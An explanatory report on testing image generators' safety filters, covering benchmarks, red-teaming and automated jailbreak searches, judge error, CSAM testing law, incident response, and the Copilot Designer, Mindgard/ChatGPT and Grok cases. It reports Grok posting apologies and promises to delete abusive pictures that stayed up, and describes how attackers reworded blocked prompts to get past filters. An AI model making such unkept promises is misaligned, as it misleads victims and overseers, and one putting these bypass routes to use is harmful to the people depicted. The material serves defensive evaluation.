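A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that anyone can run, so it allows comparisons between companies. Many image benchmarks cover only part of what a deployer needs to know.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) tests classifiers that check images for unsafe content. It contains 10,000 pictures that people labelled as safe or unsafe in 11 categories. Some came from the web and others from a gallery of AI-generated images. The AI-generated pictures tended to be noisier and more complex than the real ones, and classifiers trained only on real pictures did worse on them. A deployer that buys an old nudity detector should therefore test it on pictures from its own generator.

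T2ISafety, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, uses about 70,000 prompts to test generators on toxic content, fairness and privacy. The 12 models they tested tended to produce toxic pictures and varied widely in how well they protected privacy. All 12 were diffusion models, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial product with several checks around its model would perform.

Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition in which volunteers looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced harmful images. Quaye and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had collected more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and images. Of the images that people considered harmful, automatic checks had rated 14% as safe. The competition is the closest of the three to the problem of an ordinary user who gets gore without asking for it.

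None of these three benchmarks tests edits to an uploaded photo. Yang and colleagues' requests come from a newer benchmark, EditSafetyBench, which does. It pairs 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions each. Some instructions are neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, some ask the editor to blur or tone down sensitive content, and some ask for something harmful. The researchers ran the benchmark on a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and an OpenAI model, GPT Image 1 Mini:

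| Share of requests blocked | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Request to blur or tone down an unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral instruction, safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% |

Both systems reacted mostly to the words. When the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the picture was safe. Sexual images were the main exception, probably because companies have been building nudity detectors for many years.

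The low figure for neutral edits to unsafe pictures isn't necessarily a failure, because a newspaper may have a good reason to brighten a war photo. Yang and colleagues accept that the right response to such edits is debatable. A filter that refuses to blur a disturbing picture is harder to defend.

The safe pictures in this test had themes close to a prohibited category, which made refusals more likely. Google's model blocked 3.6% of the harmless edits to 200 ordinary photos, and OpenAI's blocked 0.7%. A deployer's false block rate therefore depends heavily on the photos in its test, so the deployer should publish a description of them.

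EditSafetyBench records only whether the system returned a picture, and some of the returned pictures may have been harmless. Its harmful instructions are also generic, because the researchers wanted to use the same ones on every picture. A deployer therefore has to add the requests it fears most. *BODYBENCH* (2026), which studies protective changes that people can make to their own photos, cites audits of Grok in which over half of the editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them. A test of a photo editor should include many requests of this kind.

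Deliberate attacks on photo editors can succeed far more often. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on a benchmark of 1,054 images in 15 risk categories. Their attacks got past the safeguards of Google's Nano Banana Pro in 80.9% of attempts and those of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in about 70%. When they counted only valid edits that their AI judge rated as highly harmful, the rates fell to 70.6% and 52.0%.

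*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces another benchmark, which uses pairs of original and edited pictures to test whether image filters can follow different policies. The plan was to turn safe pictures into harmful ones as well as the reverse, but the editing tool, Nano Banana, refused to make explicit harmful content, so the researchers could edit only from harmful to safe. Deployers that use a commercial editor to build test images may have the same problem.

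### Why one kind of test isn't enough

A fixed set of prompts is the best way to compare two versions of a product, because any difference in the results comes from the product, not the prompts. The deployer should keep part of the set secret from the people who build the filter. Otherwise they may fix how the filter handles those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

Even a secret test set goes out of date. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tried several older published attack methods on DALL·E 3, and three of them produced no picture that people confirmed as prohibited. The team's automated search succeeded in 13.3% of its attempts on the same model. A deployer that tested only with those three older methods would have found no failures.

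The team works for White Circle, which sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in showing that filters fail. But the comparison suggests why a test plan needs an automated search that adapts to the current product.

Automated search finds whatever the automatic judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. If the judge misclassifies a beige dress as bare skin, the search may produce hundreds of beige dresses. It also looks only for the kinds of failure somebody specified. A human red team can notice something nobody thought to list, such as an insult that only makes sense in one country or a cruel edit that contains no nudity. But people are slow and expensive, and two teams may get very different results, so their success rate is a poor way to compare versions of the filter.

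*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes a similar combination of methods. It evaluates seven models, including two image generators, with benchmarks, deliberate attacks and multilingual tests under one protocol.

A sensible order starts with the fixed set, which takes little effort to run and may reveal a fault that makes further testing pointless. The human red team comes next, followed by an automated search for more failures of the kinds the team found. After the company repairs a bypass, testers need fresh prompts to measure the repair, because the prompts that guided it will make the filter look better than it is.

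The deployer should rerun the fixed test set and the automated search whenever it changes the model, a filter setting or the prompt-rewriting system. A small update may not justify another full human red team, but a new editing function does.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The deployer has to define a prohibited picture in enough detail for two strangers to agree on whether a given picture is prohibited. A rule against "sexual content" is too vague. The rule should settle whether a sheer dress counts, whether swimwear counts on a real person, and what to do with a body too distorted to recognise.

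People who label pictures can disagree even when they follow detailed rules. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 pictures as explicit violations, borderline, or weak or no violations. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity but only between 0.24 and 0.38 for violence, self-injury, hate and suicide. The lower scores arose partly because the judgment often depended on context, such as whether a red liquid looked like blood. A deployer should have at least three people label each doubtful picture and should report how often they disagreed.

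Automatic judges add more errors. On pictures from four commercial generators, the older nudity detector NudeNet found 5% to 24% of the violations that people had confirmed. InternVL2, also widely used, found at least 79% of them, but at most 35% of the pictures it flagged were violations. The team chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria, which found 70% to 91% of the violations, and 51% to 68% of its flags were correct.

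These errors can ruin a study. In one rerun of an older attack method, its own judge counted 55 successes among 75 prompts, while the stricter judge counted five. A deployer could make the opposite mistake and trust a failure rate that is low because its judge misses most violations.

Before the main test, people should label a few hundred pictures from the actual product, including some that the judge passed. The deployer can use these labels to estimate how often the judge passes prohibited pictures and how often it flags permitted ones. In the main test, people should check every picture the judge flags as prohibited and a random sample of the rest. The rules have to stay fixed until the test is over.

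### White Circle's results

White Circle's main test looked for female nudity in pictures made from text, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could undress a person in a photo. The company allowed three images for each prompt and counted the attempt as a success if any of the three was prohibited. At the end of the search, the rates were:

| Generator | Flagged by the AI judge | Confirmed by people |
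|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Human review removed 35% to 45% of the apparent successes. The reviewers belonged to the research team, which is a weakness, although their decisions lowered the headline rate. The judge may also have missed some violations that nobody reviewed, so the confirmed rates could be a little low.

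The 13% attack success rate quoted in several news reports is for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI has since retired. GPT-Image-2 had a much lower rate. But the rate depends on how much the attacker has already learned. Earlier in the search, the success rates confirmed by people were only 5.2% for DALL·E 3, 5.7% for Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% for GPT-Image-2. An attack success rate means little unless the tester states the budget and the stage at which counting began.

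GPT-Image-2 was also much weaker outside nudity. Corrected for the judge's errors, its rates were 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hateful images. Nano Banana 2 reached 20.9% for violence and 47.0% for self-injury. The labels are less reliable for these categories, but a deployer with many young users shouldn't be satisfied with the nudity figure.

White Circle later tested two newer models. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed 20.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2, according to EURweb. People confirmed the failures counted in the older models' rates, but EURweb does not specify whether they did the same for the newer models. If they did not, the fair comparison would be with the older models' machine-flagged rates of 15.8% and 5.1%. The newer models would still look worse, but by much less.

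White Circle suggested that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that companies may have put capabilities ahead of safety. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* notes that neither has been proven.

OpenAI's own test of Flare suggests the opposite. In the test's sexual category, Flare showed users a prohibited picture for 1.04% of prompts, compared with 2.07% for version 2.0. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 193. That would mean two prohibited pictures from Flare and four from version 2.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

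Both results can be right. OpenAI gave both versions the same fixed prompts and tested its complete safety system, while White Circle searched for new weaknesses through software interfaces. A newer model could handle old prompts slightly better and still be easier for a determined attacker to exploit. White Circle's figures aren't enough to decide whether a deployer should switch models, but they are a good reason for the deployer to run its own search for weaknesses.

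### One picture or three

White Circle's 20.7% is the chance that at least one of three images is prohibited, so the reader has to convert it before comparing it with a test that counts single images.

Let p be the chance that one image is prohibited. If the three images are independent, the chance that all three are acceptable is (1 − p)³, so:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.207

This gives p = 1 − 0.793^(1/3), or about 7.4% per image. The same calculation turns GPT-Image-2.5-Flare's 7.8% into about 2.7%.

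Images from the same prompt usually aren't independent, because a prompt that works once is likely to work again. The rate per image would be 6.9% if every successful prompt produced exactly one prohibited image, and 20.7% if each produced three. The true rate must lie within this range, so 7.4% is close to the lowest possible value. Recording the result for every image avoids the problem.

Both ways of counting are valid, but the rate per request better describes users' experience if the app shows them three or four pictures at a time. A company could make its product look much safer than a competitor's just by reporting the rate per image while the competitor reports the rate per group of three.

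### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers make n attempts and none succeeds. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the question is how high it could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a tester makes n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the filter's failure rate is very close to 3/n when that limit is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts without a failure, the limit is about 1%. To support a limit of 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

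OpenAI's results for extremism show why the number of tests matters. Both version 2.5 models had a failure rate of 0.00%, but the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 39 prompts. With so few prompts, the true failure rate on similar ones could be as high as about 7.5%.

A single failure raises the number of attempts needed to support a 0.01% limit to about 47,000. Even a good filter will sometimes fail the test. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the limit, would still produce at least one failure in about a quarter of 30,000-attempt tests. The plan should therefore allow for a longer test if one failure occurs, so that nobody is tempted to dismiss the failure.

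The judge's misses also increase the number of attempts a test needs. If the judge catches only 70% of prohibited pictures, the tester needs about 43,000 attempts with nothing flagged, instead of 30,000.

At the prices Yang and colleagues paid, 30,000 edits would cost about $330 with OpenAI's small model and $1,170 with Google's. Writing 30,000 useful test cases costs far more. If a tester takes 50 ideas and changes a word or two in each attempt, the attempts aren't independent, and the result may show little more than how the filter handles those 50 ideas.

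Even a perfect result from 30,000 attempts supports the limit only for attempts like the ones in the test. If they were all plain requests in English, the result doesn't cover an automated search or an evader who writes in Tagalog. The deployer also needs a separate calculation for each category, because 30,000 attempts spread evenly over ten categories leave only 3,000 for each.

### Testing for child sexual abuse material

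The tolerable failure rate is lowest for CSAM, but this is also the category companies are least able to test. To measure how often a product generates it, a tester would have to try to generate it, and producing any such image could be a crime.

Watson reports that in the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images that counted as CSAM under British law, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The foundation wants companies to test new models thoroughly for this kind of misuse before releasing them.

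According to the EU regulation, the new ban on AI systems that generate CSAM should not prevent red teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from a 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse, under which member states punish acts committed without a lawful basis. The regulation therefore doesn't give every company permission to test. A company still needs to know whether the defence exists in the criminal law of the country where its testers work, which may differ between Ireland and Poland.

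In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Under such a scheme, good intentions would not protect a company that tests without authorisation. Before testing, a deployer should confirm that the rules are in force and that its authorisation covers its contractors as well as its staff.

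US federal law makes it a crime to produce or knowingly possess CSAM, and has traditionally had no general exception for safety testing. It allows a narrow defence to possession for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, but this defence would hardly help a team that plans thousands of attempts. An American company that wants to test directly needs specialist legal advice first, and most will have to use substitutes.

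The deployer can test the prompt check without creating any images by sending it prohibited requests while the image generator is disconnected, but this tests only one layer of the filter. The deployer can also use ordinary, properly licensed photos of children to measure how often the product recognises that a child is present and applies its stricter editing rules. An organisation legally permitted to hold confirmed abuse images could run the deployer's upload classifier on them and send back only the error rates.

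Researchers can also test a filter with a harmless combination of concepts. For *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu filtered pictures of children out of training data and trained models on the rest. The team then tried to make the models generate a child wearing glasses, as a legal stand-in for CSAM. The best detection method found only 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in the largest training sets. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports that attackers could get around this kind of filtering.

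The glasses test is a clever way to study which concepts a model can combine. It can't measure a complete product, because the other checks aren't designed to block images of children wearing glasses. Even 30,000 successful substitute tests wouldn't support a claimed failure rate of 0.01% for CSAM. A deployer that can't test directly should say so and rely more on limiting what the product can do, for example by refusing all edits to photos of children.

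Testing for non-consensual intimate imagery is easier because testers can use photos of adults who have agreed in writing, or realistic pictures of invented people. Yang and colleagues found that the Google and OpenAI systems' treatment of AI-generated and human-made pictures differed by less than two percentage points. That suggests invented people are a reasonable substitute, though the deployer should check this on its own product.

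### Who should run the test

Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, objects to companies grading their own models. "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's model outputs?" he asked Fortune (2026). A developer chooses the prompts, the judge and the results it publishes, and a bad result could delay an expensive launch.

White Circle wants governments to require independent tests, and it would probably gain customers if they did. Its *AI Safety for Creative Tools* advertises stress tests for companies that make design, writing and video software. A firm that sells protection benefits from alarming results, just as a developer benefits from reassuring ones. White Circle plans to publish its code and some of its judging criteria, which would let others check part of the work. It is withholding the successful prompts for good reason, but this makes the rest harder to check.

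A company that tests its own filter can do so before release, see which layer failed, and run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI could compare the pictures missed by its prompt check with those missed by its output check only because it could see what each check had decided. Outsiders usually see only a picture or a refusal, and they may reach the model through an API whose filters differ from those in the app.

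Outsiders are more useful for checking whether a company's improvements last. Ahmed and Doyle (October 2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, had repeated tests it first ran on six image generators that spring. Only one company showed real safety improvements. A company that tests once before launch and publishes the result has little reason to advertise that kind of finding.

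Independent tests don't necessarily produce comparable results. According to Infobae, Dmitrii Kharlapenko of White Circle has warned that this kind of testing has no agreed minimum standards. OpenAI's 1.04% and White Circle's 7.8% for Flare come from tests that differed in prompts, effort, access and counting method. A law that required an outside test without settling these points would let companies choose the most lenient tester.

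A large deployer should use both its own team and an outside tester. Its team can make tens of thousands of attempts to get past the filter and fix the failures it finds. The outside tester should then get access before release, bring prompts the company has never seen, and have the right to publish the result after a short delay for repairs. The tester's fee must not depend on the outcome. For a product that edits photos of real people, the outside test should be a condition of release. A small company that makes birthday cards from text could reasonably rely on the model developer's results and a few hundred tests of its own.

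For each category, both testers can publish the number of attempts and failures, the definition of a failure, the false block rate, the model version, the filter setting and the dates, without publishing a working bypass. Companies omit the number of attempts more often than any other item, and without it readers can't tell whether a failure rate of zero is based on 39 prompts or 30,000.

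## Responding when the filter fails after release

Every large image generator will produce some prohibited pictures after release, however carefully the deployer tested it. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested last year, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. A deployer therefore needs a response plan and somebody on duty, even on holidays, who can switch a function off without asking permission.

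### What to do, in order

The deployer's first job is to watch for abuse. For each function, it can track the number of requests, the share it blocks, and the share of delivered pictures that reviewers later judge prohibited. A sudden change is often the best warning. If photo edits triple overnight, someone should look at a sample that morning, even if the number of blocks hasn't changed, because a successful bypass isn't counted as a block.

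Copied wording across requests is another warning that a filter is failing. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, examined 1,625 abusive image requests that people sent to Grok within one hour in January 2026. More than half contained similar or repeated wording. The analysts had searched by keyword, which probably inflates that share, but software could easily detect the repetition even if the true share were much smaller.

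Reports also come from researchers, journalists, victims and the company's own staff. Each report should reach a person within hours. A researcher needs an answer from someone who has tried to reproduce the fault. A victim needs a form that can be submitted without having an account or knowing which model made the picture.

The deployer then has to rate the severity, which depends on what the pictures show, how easily other people can copy the method and how fast the pictures are spreading. A simple scale might look like this:

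| Severity | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | CSAM, or nude edits of real people by a method anyone can copy | Switch off the function within hours |
| High | Harmless prompts return gore or nudity | Tighten the output check the same day; switch off image generation for minors |
| Moderate | A skilled tester gets a gory picture after hundreds of attempts | Repair within days; leave the function on |

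The deployer should limit the affected function before it tries to repair the filter. It probably won't understand the fault on the first day, but it can still turn off photo editing, for example. The limit has to cover the app, the website, the API and any old versions that still work. It should also be as narrow as the fault allows, because turning off editing in a large product may block a million harmless edits a day.

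Blocking the reported wording is reasonable in the first hour, but it rarely fixes the fault. The deployer should also fix whichever check ought to have caught the image itself. People who didn't build the fix should then try to get around it with new wording, other languages and different photos. If 200 independent variations all fail to get past the filter, the success rate for similar variations is probably below 1.5%. The testers should also rerun the harmless requests, because hurried fixes tend to block too much.

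Next, the deployer should tell those affected, including the model's developer, other companies using the same model and, where the deployer can identify them, the people in the pictures. Finally, it should publish what failed, when it learned of the failure, roughly how many pictures got through and what it changed, though it can leave out the method.

### Suspending accounts without punishing innocent users

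A single block is weak evidence of abuse, but two in a row are much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the filter blocks 95% of prohibited requests and 1% of permitted ones. If one user in 1,000 asks only for prohibited images and the filter's errors are independent, a new user whose first two requests are both blocked has about a 90% chance of being an abuser.

Restricting accounts based on their total number of blocks would work badly, because an innocent user who makes 100 requests a month has about a one in four chance of getting at least two wrongful blocks. The deployer should look instead at the share of an account's requests that it blocks and at whether the user keeps rewording the same refused request. It can pause the account's image editing while a person reviews the case, and reserve permanent suspension for abuse that the reviewer confirms. Some innocent users will still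 be caught, so the deployer has to offer an appeal.

CIR recommends watching heavy users and new accounts that make many sexual requests. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts in its data had joined in 2025, but several others were much older, so account age is a weak signal by itself. Volume is a better signal, and *Follow-Up* (2026), from the AI-detection software vendor Copyleaks, describes someone who used Grok about 50 times in a day to sexualise women in workplace photos.

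Suspending heavy users won't stop abuse that has become a trend, because too many people take part. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 images, collected by AI Forensics, that Grok posted on X around New Year. About 8,500 people had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each.

Sanctions against users are more effective when users have to pay. CIR points out that a paying user is easier to identify and will find it harder to return under a new name, although X accepts some payments in cryptocurrency. This is a reason to ask for a payment card as well as filtering images, but if the filter still lets abuse through, the company is charging for abusive images.

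In the worst cases, the deployer must also report to the authorities, and a report is useful only if investigators can act on it. Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children says xAI, Grok's developer, almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless. Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of over 135,000 reports were usable when they arrived (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*).

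### Copilot Designer: a warning from inside the company

Copilot Designer was Microsoft's public image generator, built on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, spent about three months from December 2023 trying to get Microsoft and OpenAI to fix it.

One of the two problems Jones found was a weakness in DALL·E 3 that let users make disturbing, violent pictures. Microsoft told Jones to report it to OpenAI, and Jones did. In December Jones also posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers demanded its removal. In a CNN report carried by WHDH, a Boston television station, Jones said Microsoft never confirmed whether it had passed the letter on.

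OpenAI replied in January that the technique "does not bypass security systems". Microsoft said Jones should have tested the concerns properly before going public. OpenAI may have been right about its own product, but its reply did not help people using Microsoft's.

The other problem was worse for ordinary users because it occurred even when they weren't trying to bypass the filter. A request for a car accident sometimes returned a sexualised woman along with the wreckage, and a slogan from the abortion debate returned demons eating infants. Other harmless prompts produced images of teenagers with assault rifles and children taking drugs. Jones collected more than 200 worrying pictures. CNBC reproduced almost every example with the standard version of the software, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

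Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and Microsoft refused. Jones then asked for a warning to users and an adults-only rating, but the Android app was still rated "E for Everyone". On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board, asking the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports like these.

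Jones also alleged that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and didn't have enough people to investigate them. Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", although Jones had already been reporting the problem internally for three months.

Two days after the letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts named in its story. The software also blocked requests for pictures of children with assault rifles and warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. But Microsoft had acted mainly on the published examples, and the car-accident prompt still produced blood and disfigured bodies.

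Whether Microsoft should have withdrawn the whole product is debatable, since many people were using it for harmless pictures. Leaving the age rating unchanged is much harder to defend, because changing it would have taken little effort and the "E for Everyone" rating presented the app as suitable for children. Microsoft also had a working example to copy in ChatGPT. Jones said that its safeguards already dealt with many of the faults, even though it used the same OpenAI model. Microsoft was responsible for adding a better output check, although retraining DALL·E 3 was OpenAI's job.

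### ChatGPT: a repair that didn't hold

Mindgard, the British security start-up whose altered joke prompt made ChatGPT return sexualised and violent pictures, reported the fault to OpenAI in May 2026 and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently still not answered the report when Mindgard published its findings on 22 June.

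OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it. It said it had investigated the trend and added safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers made more small changes to the prompt and again got disturbing pictures.

Mindgard had previously shown that ChatGPT could produce nude deepfakes by putting real people's faces into pictures. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers got around the fix with another approach and showed the BBC a new image.

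Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, did not say how many attempts it needed, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from its account. The BBC saw how the researchers obtained the pictures and viewed some of them, which included a dead young woman covered in blood and another woman tied up and gagged. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the fault, was in tears afterwards, which is a good reason for deployers to limit how long any one person spends on this work.

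Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, called the contest between filters and bypasses "a game of cat and mouse". That is a fair defence of OpenAI for letting one bypass through, but a weaker defence of its repair. Small changes to a known prompt are the first thing an attacker will try, and OpenAI had the researchers' report to work from. It could have asked Mindgard to try to bypass the repaired filter before calling the repair finished.

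In July, Mindgard said the technique that worked on OpenAI's image generator also worked on Grok (Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026)). Grok refused every time Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed and supplied a video of a recent success. Grok's owner didn't respond to Axios. By then the BBC's story was public, so any company with an image generator had reason to ask Mindgard for the prompt and test its own product.

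### Grok: from a new button to a flood

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an official finding under Canada's privacy law, describes how xAI introduced image generation and editing in stages. The Grok account on X, which users address in public replies, gained image generation in March 2025 and photo editing about a month later. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model better at preserving a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December 2025 it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted.

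xAI and X told the commissioner that they became aware on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. On the same day, the Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. On the procedure above this was a critical failure, and the companies should have switched off edits to photos of people that day.

Grok's operators left image editing on. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times, 2026).

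The new button alone doesn't explain the 4.4 million images. It sent users to Grok's separate website, while the images came from the public account, which had been able to edit photos since the spring. People mostly seem to have copied what they saw others doing in public replies, with encouragement from the owner.

X had commercial reasons to welcome the traffic. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on 6 January that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. According to Dupré, Musk at first laughed at the pictures. He later said that users who made illegal content would face consequences.

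Victims who reported images Grok had altered got little help. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that strangers had used Grok to remove her boyfriend from a photo and undress her. She and her friends reported the pictures and heard nothing. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it had found no violation (The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026)). When people complained to Grok itself, it often generated apologies and promises to delete the pictures, but many stayed up, so a chatbot shouldn't be responsible for handling complaints about its own output.

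X could also have warned many victims without waiting for a complaint. Most deployers don't know who is in an uploaded photo, but on X, people usually prompted Grok in replies to someone else's post, so the company knew which account the photo came from. That account doesn't always belong to the person shown, but X could at least have notified its owner and offered one-click removal.

### Why the estimates differ

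Five groups or researchers tried to measure the abuse as it happened or soon afterwards. All five looked at the Grok account's public posts. They couldn't see private pictures from the app and website, and they didn't count edits that users made on the website and then posted themselves.

Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) came first. On 31 December, Copyleaks staff browsed the Grok account's photo page and counted sexualised edits of women who seemed real and hadn't visibly consented to the edits. Bouchaud's team gathered its 20,000 images without filtering by content and used a Google model to judge whether each showed a person in minimal clothing. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of posts in early January.

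Conger and colleagues obtained the total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to its own total of 4.6 million.

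| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Sexualised edits of apparently real women | About one a minute | About 60 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of the sample | No estimate |
| Genevieve Oh | 5 to 6 January | Suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 an hour | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
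| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million | About 11,400 |

The Copyleaks figure is so low mainly because it came from a brief look through a web page at the start of the surge, under a strict definition. The company called it conservative. It was useful as an early warning, but averaging it with the others would be a mistake.

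Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million arises because the larger figure includes men and children, two extra days, and anyone in swimwear or underwear. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53% of images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That puts women in minimal clothing in about 43% of all images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found, although the dates only partly overlap.

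Oh's figure is harder to reconcile. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which would imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, but the total of 4.4 million implies an average of about 20,400. Perhaps Oh captured only part of the output, or that day was quieter than most.

Sampling error has little effect on the estimate of 3 million, because 20,000 images are plenty for estimating a share near 65%. It matters more for the estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate scaled up from 101 in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Red Hot Cyber, the researchers checked all the images of children by hand after an AI model had sorted them.

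The 3 million figure covers sexualised images whether or not the people in them consented. The researchers didn't look at the prompts, so it includes both edits of real photos and images of people the model invented, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some of the real people had agreed. Copyleaks traced the start of the trend to adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising.

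If only one in ten of the 1.8 million pictures in the smaller estimate showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would still be 180,000 pictures in nine days. X didn't need an exact count before acting, because an employee could have seen the problem within an hour by looking through a random sample of 200 pictures.

### Whether the January restrictions worked

On 9 January, or late on 8 January by some accounts, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still generate images that undressed people, and Grok's website remained open to everyone. A CIR employee used the website to alter a childhood photo of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini, without logging in or proving their age. Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that a month's subscription was "not a robust solution".

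X had been blocking some phrases, and Copyleaks saw users switch to indirect wording within days. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make CSAM, and an X employee could have found them just as fast.

On 14 January X announced a broader rule under which the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. Musk posted that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Separating real people from invented ones is sensible, but the rule's effect depends on how well and where the software enforces it.

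X's changes worked fairly well on the public account. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Some of the improvement must have come from changes X made before announcing the broader rule. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

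AI Forensics found that the app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and told it that the people shown had not consented. It returned sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*).

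That fall could easily be due to chance, because there were so few prompts. The reporters didn't ask for nudity, so the test doesn't show how Grok handles the most explicit requests. But Grok still made the kind of picture X had just promised to stop on its public account. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so filters good enough to stop these plain requests already existed. xAI didn't answer detailed questions about the results and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

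### The state of Grok in late 2026

The filter seems to have improved since January. In June, researchers told WIRED that undressing real people had become harder, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about it. Their complaints are decent evidence, since they want to get around the filter. But WIRED also found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website, some of them photorealistic. The companies didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the pictures disappeared soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

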